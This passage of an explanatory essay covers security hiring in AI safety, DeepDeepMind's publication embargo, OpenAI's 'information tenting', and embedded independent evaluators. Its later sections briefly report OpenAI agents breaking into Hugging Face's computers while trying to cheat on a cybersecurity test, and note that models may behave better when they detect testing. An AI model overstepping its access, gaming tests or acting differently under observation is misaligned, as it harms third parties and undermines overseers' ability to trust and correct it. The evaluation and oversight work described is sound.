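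The 2019 figures are for demand and include biology, while Chaver counted people already working on AI and called the investigation relatively shallow. But demand must be at least as large as the number of filled posts, so the forecast of more than 25 was, if anything, too cautious. Chaver still finds a shortage of mid-career security engineers, especially those who have worked in national security or at leading AI companies or very large cloud companies. The foundation looked for much the same kind of person in 2018.

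An adviser who had mentored members of the effective altruism movement on technology careers noticed that people had begun asking how to retrain in security, so there may be plenty of beginners. The adviser warned that too many security specialists would not be ideal, even for security. An organisation with a technology team and one security specialist is probably safer than one with a security team and nobody else who understands its computers.

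A field can have too many beginners and too few senior people at the same time. In the discussion of Bloomfield's review, someone who had worked in security for the Israeli military and two start-ups argued that effective altruism mostly needed heads of security. A head of security could tell a chief executive that stealing all the company's secrets would currently cost about $100,000, then choose precautions that staff would tolerate. The reply was that mainly senior people could do this, that the whole industry had too few of them, and that people in the movement tended to be young. Training insiders could not fix that quickly, because becoming a senior security officer takes many years.

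Recruiters now seem to put less emphasis on starting with insiders. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* guide says the work suits people with security experience much better, because they can learn about AI more easily than others can learn security quickly. It also warns that their colleagues may have no security experience, so they may have to work without much feedback. That disadvantage would have been greater in 2018, when the successful candidate would have been almost alone.

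### What security professionals say about joining

While Jason Clinton led a Google security team that protected the systems behind the Chrome browser, he explained in forum comments why senior staff at large technology companies rarely left for organisations in effective altruism. At those companies, people one step below executive earned between $750,000 and $1.5 million a year. His rough guess, based on intuition, was that someone who left and returned after two years would lose about $2 million over a lifetime because of lost shares and slower promotion. He was discussing technology staff in general.

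Clinton also thought that such people could feel they were living a moral life by staying in their jobs and giving money away. He felt good when he wrote his first annual cheque to charity, and the feeling returned every year. The organisations' main advantage was offering work that was more certain to be meaningful, and he thought a promise of income if an organisation closed would also help. Nothing in his account suggests he found the community's openness off-putting.

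In 2023 Clinton organised a book club to help experienced engineers move into security, which he announced in *EA Infosec*. Participants would discuss two chapters of a security manual every fortnight for 22 weeks. He had used the same book at Google in an 18-month programme that turned general software engineers into security staff. That April he joined Anthropic as its first chief information security officer, according to a speaker's biography from Databricks, a software company. His move fits the pay explanation, since a company with investors can offer salaries and shares that a charity can't, but the biography does not give his reasons.

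Pay outside the large companies has risen to a level that would be hard to call a charity wage. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a post for an AI security researcher at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation, at $214,000 to $280,000 in San Francisco. The top of that range is little more than a third of the lowest salary Clinton gave for people just below executive, though Apollo may not be looking for someone so senior.

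*How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* (2026) is by the founder of Mileva Security Labs, a former acting technical director of the AI hub at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA. The cultural claim is mainly about people with this background. The founder recalls that people in national security already treated the security of AI as a serious strategic problem, while many practitioners and academics outside had never heard the term. The founder saw no grants for such work, so started a company, although there was no market for it and the only evidence of the problem was classified.

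This may be the best support for the cultural claim in any of these accounts. It is hard to persuade a community that settles questions by examining evidence in public if you are forbidden to show yours, though the founder does not draw that conclusion. The missing grants also suggest that people failed to find each other, since Open Philanthropy had spent more than a year looking for a security expert to work on AI and biology.

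The founder gives several other reasons why more of the world's roughly five million security professionals don't work on AI safety. For more than a decade, salespeople have offered them supposedly revolutionary AI products that did little, so many distrust claims about what AI can do. Their employers pay them to prevent ransomware, leaks of personal data and regulatory breaches, and control their training budgets. They learn from security blogs, video channels and conferences, and seldom read LessWrong. Those who become interested often can't find a job that uses their skills without starting a new career.

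Most of this comes from separate networks and employers' priorities, which fits "overlook" much better than "avoid". The founder also sells a course on AI security, and so has an interest in the view that training will fix the problem. Students reportedly finish it alarmed about AI, but they or their employers had already chosen to pay for it. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text that a language model has written or edited. Whether or not the filter was right, the post's appeal for closer ties between the two communities probably reached few of its intended readers.

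The separation has lessened. The founder had never seen more than a handful of AI security professionals in one room before a 2023 AI Security Forum event. The Forum's advisers now include Clinton and a former CISO of Google DeepMind, the kind of people Zabel and Muehlhauser had needed to help them judge candidates.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can exploit machine learning models, had the opposite problem from the one the cultural claim describes. He left Google DeepMind in March 2025 because getting permission to publish had become too difficult. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he argued that the science of security flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", because no single organisation could solve the problems in time. He wrote that he had published his recent papers only by forcing them through regardless of the rules.

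Several potential funders were interested in a security nonprofit he considered starting, which suggests that money was by then less of an obstacle for someone with his reputation. He chose to spend a year at Anthropic, partly to influence the design of large models before their release. Before accepting, he spent more than 20 hours talking to people there, from the founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they shared his view on publishing security research. He acknowledged that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances.

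## How the frontier companies closed their research

Carlini left Google DeepMind in March 2025. Within weeks, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. In July, the newspaper described new barriers between employees at OpenAI. Both companies had attracted scientists partly by letting them publish.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told a newspaper about stricter reviews and more bureaucracy, which they thought were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, describes a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that the company considers "strategic". ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports delays of up to six months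 and says some papers are never published.

The scientists said that some of the papers that ran into trouble contained techniques competitors could use, while others compared Gemini, Google's family of language models, unfavourably with its rivals. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily reports that it sometimes blocked such papers to avoid seeming hostile. A paper showing that Gemini does badly at some task contains little that a rival could build on, but customers and safety researchers would want to read it.

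One researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some staff left because of it. Another could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Google published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design.

DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. Teams working on Gemini products now have more resources than research teams. The details of the embargo come from unnamed people, and those who had left may have had grievances. But DeepMind did not deny the general change, and Carlini had described a similar problem under his own name.

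Better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given result in machine learning about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are six months ahead of its rivals' needs 2<sup>−6/8</sup>, or about 59 per cent, of the computing power they need for the same result. The six-month embargo probably gives a much smaller advantage, because the calculation assumes that all progress comes from one company and that nobody leaks or rediscovers anything.

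Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, feared that DeepMind would no longer release anything like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold2. She may be too pessimistic, since the reported embargo is mainly about generative AI, where Google's competitors are strongest.

### Information tenting at OpenAI

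OpenAI restricted conversations as well as papers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a *Financial Times* report of July 2025, which relied on several unnamed people close to the company. Under a policy called "information tenting", OpenAI shares information about a project only with people it has "read in", a phrase intelligence agencies use for admitting someone to a compartment. The policy covers code, data and conversation.

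The best-known example is o1, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. According to the AI news site The Decoder, staff working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the company also restricted where they could discuss it.

OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and physically separated part of its infrastructure from outside networks. Staff had to scan their fingerprints to enter sensitive rooms. The company tightened access to its data centres and vetted employees more strictly. The codename, the access list and the vetting resemble the formal compartments that RAND later placed at ISL3.

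Tenting slowed work that crossed teams. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, though OpenAI later began to read more people in on only the parts they needed. Partial access is harder to organise than a list of members, because someone inside the tent has to prepare a partial version for each colleague, like the summary for Ines. A safety researcher outside the tent may not know enough about a project to ask for anything.

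According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped this up after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had copied its models by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. DeepSeek did not comment. A person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode had made the company "much more rigorous", but OpenAI denied that it was reacting to a single incident. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* quotes a spokesperson as saying only that the company was investing heavily in security and privacy.

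OpenAI had already used tenting for o1 the year before DeepSeek's success, so DeepSeek cannot be the reason it invented the practice. Tenting also would not stop distillation, because anyone distilling a model can send it questions as an ordinary customer, without passing a fingerprint scanner or talking to an engineer. OpenAI reportedly added separate safeguards against distillation. DeepSeek's success probably mattered more because it showed how close a competitor was and how much that competitor could gain from learning any further secret.

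Morris (2024) reports in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner warned the board about foreign spies after the 2023 intrusion into the company's messaging system. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, Morris writes, but denied that the dismissal was connected to his warning.

### Competitors, spies and dangerous models

A company might close its research to stay ahead of competitors, to hinder foreign spies, or to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. The same secret can serve all three purposes, so a company's stated reason is weak evidence of its motive. Readers can learn more by asking whom each secrecy rule would stop.

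Commercial advantage best explains DeepMind's embargo on papers. A competitor who learns of a technique six months late may have lost the chance to use it first. The embargo does nothing to stop a spy from stealing a draft from a company server, and it is a poor defence against dangerous capabilities, since a technique that would help a terrorist now will probably still help him in six months. Commercial advantage also explains why the company would suppress unflattering comparisons, which neither guarding against spies nor preventing misuse can explain.

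OpenAI's measures would do more against spies. Tents limit what one bribed or careless employee can reveal, and offline systems make the weights harder to copy. American officials had warned technology start-ups in 2024 that foreign adversaries, including China, were trying harder to obtain their data. But the same measures also limit what an employee can take to a competitor. Wilkins notes that Meta had been recruiting OpenAI's developers, reportedly with signing bonuses as high as nine figures, and that OpenAI had signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense about a month before the report. Neither he nor the newspaper shows that the recruiting or the contract caused the new rules. City AM thought the clampdown was as much about protecting shareholder value as about guarding state secrets. It also noted that fear of Chinese espionage could lead to suspicion of staff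 of Asian descent, who make up a large share of Silicon Valley's technical workforce.

Protecting the weights has the clearest safety benefit, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards or use it without monitoring. Tents around research methods may also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI chooses projects for tents based on how dangerous they are.

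In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons could apply to a method that makes training much cheaper. An outsider can't tell which reason led the company to black out a paragraph.

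People who worry about the pace of AI might welcome the new secrecy, whatever its motive. Soares had wanted research aimed at more capable AI to become private, and a commercial embargo partly achieves this. But it also withholds results he would have had less reason to hide, such as evidence that a popular model is unreliable.

### Results without the means to check them

The companies still publish a good deal in 2026, though often without releasing the model or data behind the work. In October, OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing what produced it, so withholding the model does little harm to the mathematics. But it prevents outsiders from learning how often the model fails or how many attempts each success took.

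Reports on accidents are harder to check in this way. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face's computers while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI published an account of the incident in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published a joint account the same month. The public learned much more than it would have from a company that treated everything internal as secret.

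Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes the conditions OpenAI set for METR and Redwood. The researchers planned to spend two days there but ended up spending six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They admitted making some of these choices partly to avoid deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after the next accident.

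The investigators also had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, complained that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. In a field that published openly, other researchers could have searched the same transcripts for what the agents had missed. Here readers mostly have to trust three people who spent six days on site.

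### Why outsiders need to get in earlier

For years, companies let outside researchers test a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI has also shared unfinished versions. It gave outside laboratories early checkpoints (saved copies) of GPT-5, which they tested for skills such as hacking and for signs of deception.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst failures could happen in that period. An outsider who has only the finished model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers all its uses or how staff respond to a warning. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

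Answering such questions requires access to training records, monitoring logs and staff, which are much of what the new security rules protect. Publishing all of it would help thieves and competitors. Embedded evaluators are a compromise. They are a few outsiders who work inside the company, see secret material and publish their conclusions. This applies need-to-know to safety research, and everyone else has to rely on the evaluators' judgement.

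In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Later that month the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation but no details of how it should work.

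Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch them work or barring them from working at two laboratories at once. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position, saying that evaluators it already knew could choose their methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports and said it only removed confidential information.

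On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team of six researchers had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compared them with the teams of resident examiners that supervise large banks, and expected the METR team to spend most of its time reading internal documents.

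Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic is paying for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they examine.

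### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations that would work inside the company. One of the assessments concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
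| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the team; no published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

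The assessors will see things that outsiders previously could not. OpenAI told them they would have some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will study a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and may read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If Transluce finds that the internal model deceives its users, it can tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. Under the GPT-2 agreements of 2019, OpenAI could stop a partner's paper only on safety grounds. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI can also request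 cuts to protect intellectual property and other non-public information.

Apollo's terms make interviews hard to use. If an engineer tells the team that a monitor was off for a week during training, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team finds independent proof, such as logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes these rules in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), along with one that bars OpenAI from asking for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits an essential part of the agreement. Readers may then at least know where evidence is missing. Transluce likewise plans to list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it.

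Critics had expected more. An employee who is not on the approved list can contact Apollo's team, but the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. She said interviews matter because employees tell investigators what the investigators have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people outside the list, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, thought the company had too much say over what the assessors would investigate.

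Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's willingness to let them in without being forced to. But he concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise, and hoped it would lead to something broader. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may still make the models safer, but it is a weak form of public scrutiny.

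In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had broken rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account, and outsiders can't settle the question without knowing what information was involved. Both accounts could be partly right if the company regarded something they told evaluators as a breach. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would be a serious problem for a programme that depends on interviews.

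### Did secrecy come before the security staff?

If open publication had kept security specialists away, they should have arrived after a company became more secretive. OpenAI's history roughly fits this order. In 2020 it described how it had built GPT-3. Its GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The security build-up that the *Financial Times* described began in 2024. That year Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the NSA, joined the board, according to the trade site Design & Reuse. OpenAI also hired Dane Stuckey, formerly head of security at the data company Palantir, as its chief information security officer.

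Nakasone has the background that the cultural claim is about, and he joined OpenAI more than a year after it stopped publishing its main methods. But by then the company also had far more money and far more to lose. Investors valued it at nearly $300 billion by July 2025, and its models had become products that competitors wanted to match. A company in that position has good reason to stop publishing its methods and to hire people who can protect them, whatever either profession thinks of the other's culture. The dates therefore fit both explanations.

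OpenAI's reported security build-up fits less well with the idea that a company hires security staff as soon as it has something to steal. OpenAI had valuable weights in 2020, four years before that build-up. Part of the gap may only reflect what newspapers covered, because the reports describe an expansion and do not say when OpenAI hired its first security specialists. The company was also working with some outside specialists before the expansion. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) dates the company's cybersecurity grants to 2023 and counts 28 funded projects, on subjects such as using AI to defend computers. These grants supported security research but did not necessarily improve OpenAI's own security.

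Anthropic kept its models' weights private from the start and made no comparable retreat from openness before expanding its security team. That team grew from two part-timers in early 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, as the company's models became commercial products.

Google is probably the most useful comparison. It employed large security teams for years while DeepMind's researchers published freely, so one company could have both, although the two groups may have had little to do with each other. DeepMind restricted its papers after Google merged it with a group closer to the company's products. By then ChatGPT, built on the transformer design that Google had published, had surprised Google and led it to declare a "code red".
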